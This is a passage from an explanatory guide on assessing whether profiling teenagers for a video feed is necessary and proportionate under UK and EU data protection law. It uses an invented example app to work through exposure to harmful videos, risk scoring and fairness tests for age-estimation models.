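For 70% and 72%, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points with 600 sessions per feed and 1.3 points with 10,000, so the smaller test could not distinguish the 2-point gain from zero. The formula assumes that sessions are independent, but sessions by the same teenager tend to be alike, so the company should survey each teenager once or adjust its calculation.

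A company must finish its DPIA before launch, when it has no usage history to test. It can launch the feed with the least data, update the DPIA to cover a trial, and then add one type of data at a time for a test group. The company drops any type that brings no worthwhile gain. Removing it later is harder because other teams may depend on the data by then.

### Experiments on real feeds

There appears to be no published randomised experiment that compares personalised and unpersonalised feeds among under-18s. The closest recent UK research, Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), tested limits on social media use and left the feeds unchanged. Researchers interviewed 309 young people aged 13 to 17 and their parents, and then some of the teenagers spent a month limiting each app to 15 minutes a day, not using social media at night or going without the apps. Participants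 reported better sleep and some isolation from friends. The government has since announced that it will block social media platforms from serving under-16s (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move*, 2026). On those platforms, the question of whether profiling children is necessary would then mainly concern 16- and 17-year-olds.

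An experiment on children is feasible. In Ofcom's *Testing user controls with children* (2025), 2,403 UK children aged 13 to 17 signed up to a mock video app and watched harmless clips. The researchers compared ways of presenting safety controls, with about 600 children in each group. A study of that size could detect the 8-point gain in the example. It could not test the last 2 points, because the groups are too small and children on a mock app have no viewing history.

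The evidence is better for adults. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Neither change had a significant effect on wellbeing.

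Turning the algorithm on and turning it off may have different effects because people keep following accounts they found through it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led users to follow new accounts, mostly those of conservative activists, and that users still followed them after it was turned off. The same could happen in the example app, where the feed without profiling draws on the accounts that users follow. If earlier recommendations led teenagers to those accounts, part of the 62% results from profiling. The company should therefore run the comparison on new users as well as existing ones.

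A larger experiment, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025), found a much bigger fall in use. It covered 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, and for a month 2 million of them saw randomly chosen posts instead of a personalised feed. Their time on the app fell by 35%, although they viewed only 14% fewer posts. Survey answers suggested that the users most affected moved to other apps. But few companies would replace a profiled feed with a random one, and a feed of popular or carefully selected videos would probably lose fewer users.

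Netflix data give a better idea of how the gains are spread. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) used the records of two million US users to build a statistical model of viewing, and checked some of its predictions against a randomised experiment. It estimated that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix replaced its current recommendations with random ones, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles, and by 4% if it went back to the kind of personalised system it used a decade earlier. Popularity alone therefore accounts for 4 of the 16 points between random recommendations and the current system, the older personalisation adds 8, and the newer methods add the last 4. The returns diminish, as in the example app. But the study compares algorithms, not amounts of data, and choosing a film on a subscription service is quite unlike scrolling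 through short clips.

Zielnicki and colleagues also show why a company cannot prove that profiling is necessary by reporting that teenagers watch most of what it recommends. They compared how likely users were to watch a title Netflix had recommended to them with how likely an average user was to watch it without a recommendation. Tastes that the first group already had accounted for 51.3% of the difference. Some of those users would have found the title anyway, so a company can show what its recommendations added only by comparing its feed with another.

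Older experiments also found that people use chronological feeds less, though none was designed to study children. *Bonsai* (2025) reports that a group of Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day in late 2021. It also reports that Meta's 2020 tests of partly chronological feeds cut time spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. The Star's *Social media use falls if algorithm based feeds removed study finds* (2023) describes a study of the 2020 US election, led by Andrew Guess of Princeton University, in which removing the algorithm reduced use but did not change political attitudes.

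Nearly all of these studies measure use. They are good evidence that profiling keeps people on an app for longer, and a company with that purpose could cite them. They are much weaker evidence that profiling helps people find what they want, since someone may spend less time on a feed because it is worse or because it is easier to leave. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which reports an experiment at Netflix, comes closer because it attributes the higher engagement from better recommendations to users being more likely to find something to play. But playing something does not show that the user was glad to have watched it. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value of recommendations to users, and anyone who relies on viewing time in a DPIA should be as careful.

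Companies that run their own tests should change only the data used to make recommendations. Personalised feeds usually come with autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications, which makes the effect of personalisation hard to isolate. *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making* acknowledges this problem in its own 14-day experiment on Chinese undergraduates. If the example app switched off autoplay along with profiling, the company could not tell which change had made the difference.

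### The case for profiling

Platforms can reasonably argue that some profiling protects children. If a 13-year-old gives a false date of birth, the app cannot apply the settings meant for her unless it estimates her age another way. Her behaviour is one source of evidence, though models make mistakes. The ICO accepts age assurance and safeguarding as reasons to have profiling on by default. This justifies the data that the age model needs, but not 400 topic scores used to hold her attention. The company should test separately whether each model is necessary. To avoid function creep, it should also keep the signals it gathers to estimate age out of the ranking model.

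Feeds without profiling can also be worse for some children. In India, Kalra found that showing people random posts reduced the number of toxic posts they saw by 27% on average. But users who had previously seen very few toxic posts saw more of them, about 13 in a month compared with 10 for similar users who kept the personalised feed. The algorithm had been filtering out toxic posts for those users. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok, found that accounts that avoided mental health videos saw far fewer of them within a week, though the videos did not disappear. If the example app forgot everything at the end of each session, a teenager who had skipped every clip about dieting would have to start again the next time she opened it.

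This objection is strong against an unfiltered feed without profiling, but weaker against one that draws on videos the company has already checked for the age group, because the company does not need to learn from each child what to leave out. The company could also keep just a short list of a teenager's "not interested" taps and blocked topics, which would carry over between sessions without a record of everything she has watched. The list might be sensitive, since blocking videos about self-harm could reveal something about her, so the company would have to protect it and keep it out of the ranking and advertising models.

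An average can also hide large gains for some children. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that recommending only popular titles would make viewing much less diverse, and that personalisation most benefits titles with a sizeable but specific audience. Leysen and colleagues found that users with histories of similar length could need very different shares of them, perhaps because some people's tastes are harder to predict. In the example app, the full history's average gain of 2 points could come from a gain of 20 points in the tenth of sessions by teenagers with unusual interests, and no gain in the rest. The company should therefore report how the gain varies between users as well as the average. If it found such a pattern, it could offer use of the full history as a setting that is off by default, so that those teenagers could get the better feed without the company building a long-term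 profile of everyone else.

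## Weighing harm to children against the benefit

Even when extra data improve a feed, the company must show under the proportionality test that the gain justifies the effect of the processing on children. In the example app, using the full history raised the share of successful sessions by two percentage points, so the company has to work out what harm that processing does to its teenage users.

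The EDPB expects the controller to set out the benefits and check that the disadvantages for people's rights do not outweigh them. Its explainer includes benefits to the individual, the organisation and society, while the form mentions only the individual and society. In the UK, the ICO's *Best interests of the child*, the first standard of the Children's Code, makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration", a phrase from Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Some balancing is still unavoidable, because companies may pursue profit and the interests of two children sometimes conflict. But the ICO thinks commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. The UK GDPR does not mention the best-interests principle, but the ICO takes it into account when considering compliance and expects companies to do the same, according to its *What should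 our general approach be to handling children’s personal information?*

Children's rights are relevant to both the harms and the benefits. The Convention also covers access to information, play and contact with other people. Lievens points out in *The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child* that services using children's data can support these rights as well as challenge them. For example, a feed that leads a 15-year-old to videos by people with the same disability gives her information as well as entertainment.

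The ICO's *Assessing likelihood and magnitude of impacts* suggests scoring benefits the same way as risks, by how likely they are and how large. It also tells companies to balance the remaining risks against the benefits separately for each element of a service, so a video app cannot justify autoplay by pointing out that teenagers value its search function.

### Harm from a feed that works as designed

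Part 3 of the EDPB's draft template covers the effects of the system as planned, including risks that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed". Part 4 adds risks that arise when something goes wrong, such as a software bug, a wrong setting, an employee who looks up data without permission or an outside attack. *One template to rule them all*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, calls this distinction perhaps the template's most noteworthy idea.

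The same video can belong in either part, depending on why the child saw it. Suppose a 13-year-old sees a clip promoting an extreme diet. If a faulty update switched off the filter for her age group, the company should record the risk in part 4, and an engineer can repair the filter. If the filter was working and the ranking model recommended the clip because she had watched similar ones to the end, the risk belongs in part 3. In that case the system is working as designed, and it will keep recommending such clips until the company changes the model's data, weights or rules.

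People trained in data security are likely to miss the second kind of case because they look for failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The example app could let only authorised systems read the girl's viewing history, keep that history accurate and never go down, yet still show her diet videos every day. The EDPB's form may reinforce this habit with its note in part 4 that controllers should identify "at least" the threats of illegitimate access, undesired modification and disappearance of data. The harms listed in the ICO's *How do we do a DPIA?*, its guidance for organisations in general, include identity theft, financial loss, loss of confidentiality and the re-identification of people in disguised data, but not lost sleep.

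CEDPO (2026), a European confederation of data protection bodies, told the EDPB that the distinction between the two parts may not be clear to many users and that business teams could see it as redundant. It also asked for room to separate risks to confidentiality, integrity and availability. That would make part 4 easier to connect with existing security work, but it would not help identify harms a feed causes when it works as intended. The clearer explanation of the distinction that CEDPO also requested would help more.

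The controller uses the harms listed in part 3 to judge proportionality, then scores them in part 4 alongside the accidents and attacks. A controller that leaves part 3 nearly empty therefore distorts both the proportionality judgment and the risk scores.

### The harms in the Children's Code

The Children's Code has a list of harms much better suited to feeds. The ICO requires companies to consider whether their processing could cause, permit or contribute to each one. The examples and measures below are invented for the video app.

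| Harm in the Code | How the feed could contribute | What the company could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Recommends dangerous stunts to users who finish stunt clips | Such clips shown per teenager |
| Grooming or sexual exploitation | Leads adults who mostly watch children to more children's videos | Adult accounts with this viewing pattern |
| Social anxiety, low self-esteem, bullying or peer pressure | Shows more idealised bodies after a user pauses on one | Share of each teenager's feed |
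| Harmful or inappropriate content | Ranks it highly because people watch it to the end | Harmful clips per 10,000 shown, and per teenager |
| Misinformation or undue restriction of information | Repeats false health claims, or filters out support for gay teenagers | Accuracy of top health clips; wrongly removed clips |
| Excessive risk-taking or unhealthy behaviour | Strings together clips about extreme diets | Longest run of such clips |
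| Undermining parental authority | Sends notifications after a bedtime set by a parent | Notifications sent in those hours |
| Loss of autonomy or rights | Barely reacts to "not interested" taps | Change in a topic's share after a tap |
| Compulsive use or attention deficit disorders | Rewards clips that are hard to stop watching | Users who repeatedly exceed their own time limit |
| Excessive screen time | Starts another clip automatically | Hours per day, by age |
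| Interrupted or inadequate sleep | Keeps recommending clips late at night | Viewing after midnight on school nights |
| Economic exploitation or unfair commercial pressure | Shows the heaviest users the most adverts | Adverts per day for the top 1% of viewers |

The Code ends its list with any other significant economic, social or developmental disadvantage, so a company cannot limit its assessment to these twelve. For recommender systems on social media and video platforms, the ICO's *Children's code strategy* (2025) focuses on children receiving more harmful content than they otherwise would and staying on a platform to the detriment of their wellbeing. By the end of May 2025, the ICO had engaged with seven platforms on these points, and none had yet made changes.

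### Who sees the harmful videos

The company behind the example app can measure the first of the ICO's two concerns directly. During the trial of the three feeds, moderators check a random sample of the videos shown to teenagers and count those that promote self-harm, extreme diets or dangerous stunts. The rates per 10,000 videos are invented, and the daily totals assume that all 200,000 teenagers use the same feed and are shown 20 million videos over a million sessions a day.

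| Feed | Harmful videos per 10,000 shown | Harmful videos shown per day | Successful sessions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profiling | 4 | 8,000 | 620,000 |
| Current session | 5 | 10,000 | 700,000 |
| Full history | 9 | 18,000 | 720,000 |

Using signals from the current session brings 80,000 more successful sessions a day and 2,000 more harmful videos, or 40 successful sessions for each harmful video. Adding the full history brings 20,000 more successful sessions and 8,000 more harmful videos, or 2.5 for each harmful video. If the company compared just the first and last rows, it would report a ratio of 10 and hide the second step's much lower ratio. No formula can determine how many successful sessions make up for one video about self-harm. But whatever number the company chooses, the case for the full history is far weaker than the case for session signals.

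Even the full-history feed looks fairly safe on average, at 0.09 harmful videos per teenager a day, or one every 11 days. Suppose, though, that 1% of the teenagers, 2,000 people, receive half of the 18,000 harmful videos shown each day. They see 4.5 each a day. The other 198,000 share the remaining 9,000, which is about 0.045 each a day, or one every 22 days. The most exposed group sees harmful videos at about 100 times the rate of everyone else.

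The average of 9 per 10,000 fits neither group in this example, because the rate is 450 per 10,000 for the 2,000 teenagers and about 4.5 for the rest. If the session-based feed spread its harmful videos evenly, 99% of teenagers would see slightly fewer of them on the full-history feed. Typical users could then rate the full-history feed higher in a survey for both enjoyment and safety, even though nearly all the damage fell on people the survey hardly reached.

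Chance would not produce this pattern. If harmful videos landed on teenagers at random, the number each saw in a day would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.09, and the probability of seeing four or more would be about:

e^(−0.09) × 0.09⁴ / 24 ≈ 2.5 in a million

Among 200,000 teenagers, that is one person every two days. Finding 2,000 people a day at that level would be strong evidence that the feed was directing the videos to them.

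The company would also need to know whether the same people are affected each day. If they are, each sees about 135 harmful videos in a 30-day month. If the group changed completely every day, each teenager might have one bad day in every hundred, which is probably a smaller problem. Daily totals cannot distinguish the two, so the company has to follow a sample of users over several weeks, using coded identities and setting a date for deleting the records. It should report the median and 99th-percentile exposure, and the number of teenagers whose exposure exceeded a limit it chose in advance.

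Meta has found uneven exposure on Instagram, though much less extreme than in the example. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal study of posts that dwelt on certain body parts, judged body types or related to disordered eating. Researchers manually sampled what teenagers saw over three months. Such posts made up 10.5% of what 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram saw, and 3.3% of what the other teenagers in the study saw, according to The Express Tribune's version of the Reuters story, *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta*. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, criticises Meta for measuring harmful content by its "prevalence", an overall rate like the 9 per 10,000 in the example.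 Such a rate is useful for tracking the whole platform but cannot reveal a gap between groups.

### Scoring likelihood and severity

Companies that multiply likelihood by severity usually rate them in words instead of using measured probabilities. One of the ICO's sample assessments rates likelihood as remote, possible or probable and severity as minimal, significant or severe. It classes a possible, significant harm as a medium risk and a possible, minimal harm as a low risk.

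Multiplying a likelihood rank by a severity rank can mislead, because on scales from 1 to 3, a remote but severe harm scores 3 and so does a probable but minimal one. The EDPB warns in a footnote to its form that a controller may have to treat an extremely serious harm as unacceptable however rarely it expects the harm to occur. The ICO also accepts that a high risk can come from a high probability of some harm or a lower possibility of serious harm.

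The word "remote" needs particular care because a 1% chance of belonging to the most exposed group sounds remote to one teenager but means 2,000 teenagers in the example app. The EDPB lists very large numbers of people and children's involvement among the factors that can raise a risk score. A company could avoid much of the argument over likelihood words such as "remote" by writing the expected number of children affected next to each one.

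Scores should also differ by age where the evidence differs by age. The ICO's *Age appropriate application* divides children into five bands: 0 to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 12, 13 to 15, and 16 to 17. The ICO's *Age and developmental stages* describes 10- to 12-year-olds as particularly susceptible to reward-based systems and 13- to 15-year-olds as prone to comparing themselves unfavourably with others. Many 16- and 17-year-olds cope better online, but the ICO warns against expecting them to be as resilient as adults.

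The company might record these scores for the full-history feed. It counts a risk as high if a severe harm is possible or a significant harm is probable.

| Risk | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated videos promoting extreme diets | Possible, severe: high | Possible, severe: high |
| Feeling worse after comparison with idealised bodies | Probable, significant: high | Possible, significant: medium |
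| Theft of viewing histories | Remote, severe: medium | Remote, severe: medium |

The company should not lower its severity rating for the diet videos for older teenagers just because most of them would be unaffected. The ICO wants a precautionary approach to severity because some children are less resilient than others, and an eating disorder is serious at 17 too. The table also needs a column for children of 10 to 12 if the company has reason to think some have joined with false dates of birth.

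### Evidence about severity

Exposure is easier to measure than severity, since a log can show that a teenager saw 135 harmful videos in a month but not how they affected her. The ICO suggests drawing on consultation with children and parents, published research, worked-out scenarios, complaints, child development specialists, and outside reviews. A clinician who treats eating disorders could examine a month of such a teenager's feed, with identifying details removed, and judge whether she would worry about a patient who was seeing it.

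Complaints are weak evidence of harm from recommendation systems. The ICO notes that they are less suitable for effects children cannot see, such as those of algorithms. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of potentially harmful videos on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai, found that most respondents had encountered such content but that many reported little discomfort. They may have been unharmed, or they may have grown used to the videos. Either way, a company that counts only complaints will underestimate exposure.

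Research on social media and mental health is divided, and much of it does not isolate the effect of the recommender system. *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026) found only a weak link between time spent and anxiety or depression. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026), an opinionated article on a site that has long disputed claims of widespread harm, presents two large studies as further evidence against those claims. *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026), which discusses the ban for under-16s, describes a lack of clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents.

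The type of use may matter more than the number of hours. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, reports on a five-year study of more than 11,000 US adolescents. The results suggest that compulsive use and depressive symptoms can reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, but the researchers found no similar cycle for anxiety. The study was observational, so it cannot rule out other causes. The example app still has a reason to measure how often teenagers try and fail to stop watching, as well as how long they watch.

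Experiments that limit social media use have produced little evidence of benefit among young adults. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 participants, in which instructions to stay below 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve mental health. But the vast majority exceeded their limits, so the result is better evidence about telling people to cut down than about cutting down. It also gives companies reason to be wary of listing a voluntary time limit as their main safeguard against compulsive use.

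Research that looks more closely at the feeds themselves gives more cause for concern, but weaker evidence about cause and effect. *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* reports interviews with 27 UK young people aged 14 to 19, who brought screenshots of their TikTok and Instagram recommendations. They said that their feeds reinforced whatever they engaged with, that their mood and what they saw affected each other, and that they felt little control even when they understood how the system worked. *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing*, which also drew on 27 interviews and probably used the same participants, found that participants saw both benefits and risks in recommended content and thought younger adolescents were more vulnerable. Interviews can identify how harm might arise, but not how common it is. Audits with test accounts have found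 that TikTok users who search for help and engage with mental health videos can receive supportive and harmful material together.

Meta's researchers stressed that their study did not prove that Instagram made teenagers feel worse about their bodies, The Express Tribune reported. Teenagers who already felt bad about their bodies may have lingered on body-focused posts, and the feed may have responded by showing them more. For a DPIA, a feed that shows the most body-focused content to the people most troubled by it is still a by-design risk, whether the distress or the content came first.

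A feed can also seriously harm a few children even if its average effect is small. Suppose the full-history feed worsened the mental health of the most exposed 2,000 of the app's 200,000 teenagers by half a standard deviation, a substantial effect, and had no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 standard deviations. An experiment with the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations needs about 15.7/d² people in each group, so this one would need roughly 630,000 per group, more than three times the number of teenagers on the app.

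This argument lets anyone explain away a null result by imagining a hidden group of victims. The company can guard against that by defining the exposed group in advance and studying it directly. If teenagers who see several harmful videos a day fare no better when the company reduces their exposure, there is less reason to worry about severe harm.

### Acting before the evidence is settled

The ICO's *Detrimental use of data*, standard 5 of the Children's Code, bars companies from using children's data in ways that are obviously harmful, that research has shown to be harmful, or that go against government advice or industry codes. If an official body has formally recommended precaution about a particular use, companies should also avoid it while researchers are still working out whether it does harm.

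The ICO is cautious about features that prolong use, such as reward loops, continuous scrolling, notifications and autoplay. It draws on advice from the UK's Chief Medical Officers, who called for more research on screen-based activities and, in the meantime, advised technology companies to take a precautionary approach and remove addictive capabilities. The ICO therefore considers that using personal data to make it hard for children to leave is likely to breach the GDPR's fairness principle. It wrote this when the government had no formal position on such features, well before ministers announced that they would block social media for under-16s.

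This kind of precaution requires a formal recommendation, not just alarming news coverage, and it covers only features that use personal data. If the example app automatically played the same next clip for everyone, standard 5 would not directly apply. It would apply if the app used a teenager's history to choose the clip, and the ICO tells companies to avoid data-driven autoplay.

The weight on viewing time is harder to classify. The ICO's *Detrimental use of children’s information*, part of its audit toolkit, tells companies not to use personal information to incentivise continued use. The company could argue that a good recommendation is no more an incentive than a good book, but it would need evidence that the extra viewing benefits the teenagers, because its formula rewards viewing time, which brings in more adverts.

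Some teenagers can be worse off without personalisation, but the company in the example can at least compare their losses with the harm avoided. If it switched from the full history to session signals, each teenager would lose about one successful session every ten days. If the session-based feed spread harmful videos evenly, the 2,000 most exposed teenagers would go from seeing 4.5 harmful videos a day to one every 20 days. That reduction would justify the switch even if the harm later proves smaller than feared. Giving up session signals as well would remove another 2,000 harmful videos a day, but each teenager would lose two successful sessions every five days. Before deciding, the company should find out which teenagers see those videos.

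## Checking for bias between groups of children

The teenagers who see most of the harmful videos may be mainly girls, or disabled, or from families that speak a minority language at home. An average for all 13-to-17-year-olds would not reveal this, so a company has to compare groups.

Step 4 of the ICO's Children's Code procedure requires a company to describe its "measures to ensure accuracy, avoid bias and explain use of AI". The DPIA template in the ICO's *Annex D* contains a single question on how a company that uses AI will avoid bias and explain its use. The template does not specify which groups to compare, how to measure bias or how large a difference is acceptable. A company could reply that its engineers "test regularly for bias", and a reader of the DPIA would not know what they had tested.

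In the example app, the age model may misjudge some groups of teenagers more often than others. The feed may serve teenagers less well than adults, and it may show more harmful or stereotyped videos to some groups of teenagers than to others. These faults need separate tests, because fixing one may not fix the others.

### Fairness in law and in statistics

Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR requires companies to process personal data fairly, but the law does not define fairness. Computer scientists have many precise definitions. *Fairness and Data Protection Impact Assessments* (Kasirzadeh and Clifford, 2021) concludes that those definitions can fill only part of this gap in a DPIA.

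The legal principle of fairness covers how processing affects people, whether they would expect it and whether the company is open about it. Under the EDPB's guidance on fairness, companies should also avoid exploiting people's vulnerabilities and should correct imbalances of power. Statistical measures of fairness are narrower and mostly compare how a system treats different groups or similar individuals. If the example app kept teenagers of every ethnicity awake until 1 am, it would pass any comparison between ethnic groups but still treat all of them unfairly. Similarly, the ICO's *Expectations for age assurance and data protection compliance* says that even accurate age checks are unlikely to be fair if the company is not clear about how it uses people's information.

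Some statistical definitions also work poorly. The simplest is blindness, which means withholding the sensitive characteristic from the model. Kasirzadeh and Clifford point out that other data, such as a postcode, can stand in for it. On a video feed, such substitutes include the language of the clips a teenager watches and the accounts she follows. Another definition requires a model to make the same prediction about a person as it would if she belonged to a different group. To test that for ethnicity, the company would have to guess what a girl would have watched if she had grown up in another community.

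Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and a system usually cannot satisfy all the desirable ones at once. Kasirzadeh and Clifford therefore warn that companies choosing their own measure have great freedom to call their processing fair. They do not reject statistical measures, and they think a thorough DPIA is a large part of acting fairly. But a company that reports a good score should explain why it chose that measure, and preferably record the reason before running the test.

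### One age model and three measures

Suppose the example app's age model recognises 180,000 of the 200,000 teenagers, or 90%, as under 18. The teenagers it misses get the adult feed. One ethnic group includes 20,000 of the teenagers, and the model misses 4,000 of them, or 20%. It misses 16,000 of the other 180,000, or 8.9%. Teenagers in the group are therefore 2.25 times as likely as the others to get the adult feed, a difference that can't be seen from the overall figure of 90%.

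At 100 videos each per day, the 4,000 teenagers see 400,000 videos from the adult feed daily. If that feed contains 30 harmful videos per 10,000 and the teenage feed contains 9, the errors expose them to 840 extra harmful videos a day. If the model missed only 8.9% of the group, about 2,200 fewer teenagers would get the adult feed.

Engineers and regulators can easily confuse the names of these errors. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it a false positive when software passes a 16-year-old as an adult. An engineer whose model detects minors would call the same mistake a false negative. A plain description, such as "teenagers treated as adults", is clearer than either term.

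The company could compare the groups on any of these measures:

- **Equality of opportunity** compares recognition rates: teenagers labelled under 18 ÷ all teenagers in the group.
- **Statistical parity** compares how often the model applies the label: users labelled under 18 ÷ all users in the group.
- **Predictive parity** compares how often the label is right: teenagers labelled under 18 ÷ all users labelled under 18.

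Suppose the supplier improves the model until, in every group, it recognises 90% of teenagers and wrongly labels 5% of adults as teenagers. The app has as many teenagers as adults among its users in the ethnic group, while most of its other users are adults.

| | Ethnic group | All other users |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| Adults | 20,000 | 780,000 |
| Teenagers labelled under 18 | 18,000 | 162,000 |
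| Adults labelled under 18 | 1,000 | 39,000 |
| Recognition rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of users labelled under 18 | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Share of labels that are right | 94.7% | 80.6% |

The model now satisfies equality of opportunity but fails the other two tests. No useful model can satisfy all three unless the groups have the same mix of ages. Even a model that made no mistakes would fail statistical parity, because it would label 50% of the ethnic group's users and only about 19% of the others. A model that wrongly labels some adults has a further problem. If b is the proportion of teenagers in a group, r the recognition rate and f the proportion of adults wrongly labelled, the share of labels that are right is:

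rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

With r and f equal in both groups and f above zero, this share must differ whenever b differs.

Statistical parity would be a dangerous target here because a company could meet it while giving most of the ethnic group's teenagers the adult feed. To label the same 20.9% of users in both groups, the model could label only 8,375 of the ethnic group's 40,000 users. Even if every label were right, it would miss 11,625 of the group's 20,000 teenagers, or 58%.

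The recognition rate is the best measure for this model because a teenager the model misses loses the protections meant for her. The company should also report the proportion of adults wrongly labelled as teenagers, since these adults lose features or have to prove their age. An appeals process mainly helps those adults. A 14-year-old who gets the adult feed may not know about the mistake or may not want it corrected, so the company cannot use a low number of appeals as evidence that the model works equally well for every group.

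### Evidence on age estimation

*Behavioural profiling for age assurance* (Shaffique and van der Hof, 2025) reports that the ICO accepts age estimates based on behaviour if the company is confident enough that they are accurate and fair, and does not reuse the data for other purposes. Outsiders have little evidence to check either condition. Shaffique and van der Hof found no public figures on the accuracy of Meta's model, which uses signals such as birthday greetings. In the Irish regulator's 2023 decision on TikTok, the references to the company's age verification technology were blacked out.

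Shaffique and van der Hof warn that these models assume people of the same age behave in similar ways online. The assumption may fail for disabled or neurodivergent users, and for people from cultures that are rare in the training data. A model that relies on birthday greetings, for example, would have less data on a child whose family does not celebrate birthdays. Sharing a device also mixes several people's behaviour, so a teenager who uses her mother's tablet may look older than one with her own phone. These are plausible reasons for unequal errors, but nobody has published error rates showing how large the differences are.

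In 2024, NIST used about 11.5 million photos, including mug shots and images from border crossings, to test software that estimates age from faces. ID Tech Wire's *No Clear Winner in NIST Age Estimation Assessment* reports that no algorithm was best at everything and that accuracy varied with sex, region of birth, age and image quality. According to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of methods for checking age, even the best algorithms in that study misjudged teenagers' ages by an average of about three to five years. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* describes falling average errors and smaller demographic differences among the newest algorithms that NIST had tested by May 2026.

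An average error does not show whether a model guesses too high or too low, which matters a great deal near the age of 18. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) found that a model overestimated the ages of younger people and underestimated those of older people in every dataset tested, switching at around age 30 to 40. If a model guesses two years too high, it classifies a 16-year-old as an adult, but if it guesses two years too low, it still classifies them as a child. So a company could find the same average error in two groups even though the model mistook many more teenagers for adults in one of them.

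A model's errors can also depend on the combination of sex and ethnicity. *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* (2025) reports an average error of only 1.62 years for 15-to-19-year-olds, but across all ages its model made larger errors for female subjects than for male ones in every ethnic group except Asian people. A company that tested by sex and by ethnicity separately would miss that exception. The training photos were unbalanced by age, sex and ethnicity, so the pattern may not hold for other models, but the result is a good reason to test combinations such as girls from one ethnic group.

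Some methods may avoid differences by skin tone but have other drawbacks. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026) tested software that judges age from photos of the back of the hand, and found no significant difference in performance between people with light, medium and dark skin. At the recommended setting, the best model passed 6% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults using one photo, and none when it averaged four. But it passed only about 48% of adults in either case. If the example app used this setting, more than half its adults would need another way to prove their age.

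The company could offer several ways to check age, as the ICO (2025) suggests in an equality assessment of its Children's Code strategy. Someone whose age one model gets wrong, based on their face or behaviour, could then choose another check. This helps adults whom the model has wrongly restricted, but it does little for the 4,000 missed teenagers in the example, because they would have to volunteer for a check that could remove their access to the adult feed.

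### Recommendations for children and for adults

Recommender systems may learn adults' tastes better than children's because adults usually supply most of the training data, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera found that personalised music recommendation algorithms served 12-to-16-year-olds as well as, and sometimes better than, the 17-to-29-year-olds who dominated the data.

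A follow-up covered films, music and books. Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, hid part of each user's history, trained several algorithms on the rest and checked whether they recommended the hidden items. The researchers scored the results with nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when those items appear near the top of the list. One widely used personalised algorithm, iALS, gave these results:

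| Dataset | Children's share of users | nDCG for children | nDCG for the main adult group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 3.7% | 0.292 | 0.322 | Yes, worse for children |
| Music | 8.2% | 0.038 | 0.030 | Yes, better for children |
| Books | 7.2% | 0.106 | 0.080 | No |

The "main adult group" in the music data again included 17-year-olds. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the datasets differ greatly in size and in how many items people choose. For films, children's recommendations scored about 9% lower than adults'. For music, children's scored higher, probably because children listened to more popular songs and recommendation algorithms tend to favour popular items. For books, the nDCG scores did not differ significantly, but the genres recommended to children matched their past reading less closely than was the case for adults.

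Training a separate model on children's data to correct the bias often made their results worse. With iALS, children's score on films fell from 0.292 to 0.197, and on books from 0.106 to 0.034. The film data included only 218 children and the book data 266, so a platform with 200,000 teenagers might get better results. Even so, the company should test such a model before presenting it as a safeguard.

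None of these datasets covers short videos, and the music data used to test the algorithms came from 2009. The datasets also record choices people made under earlier systems, which may already have favoured some items. The example app could run the same comparison on its own users, measuring the share of sessions in which they found something they wanted. It should also compare 13-to-15-year-olds with 16- and 17-year-olds, because the older teenagers' tastes may be closer to adults'.

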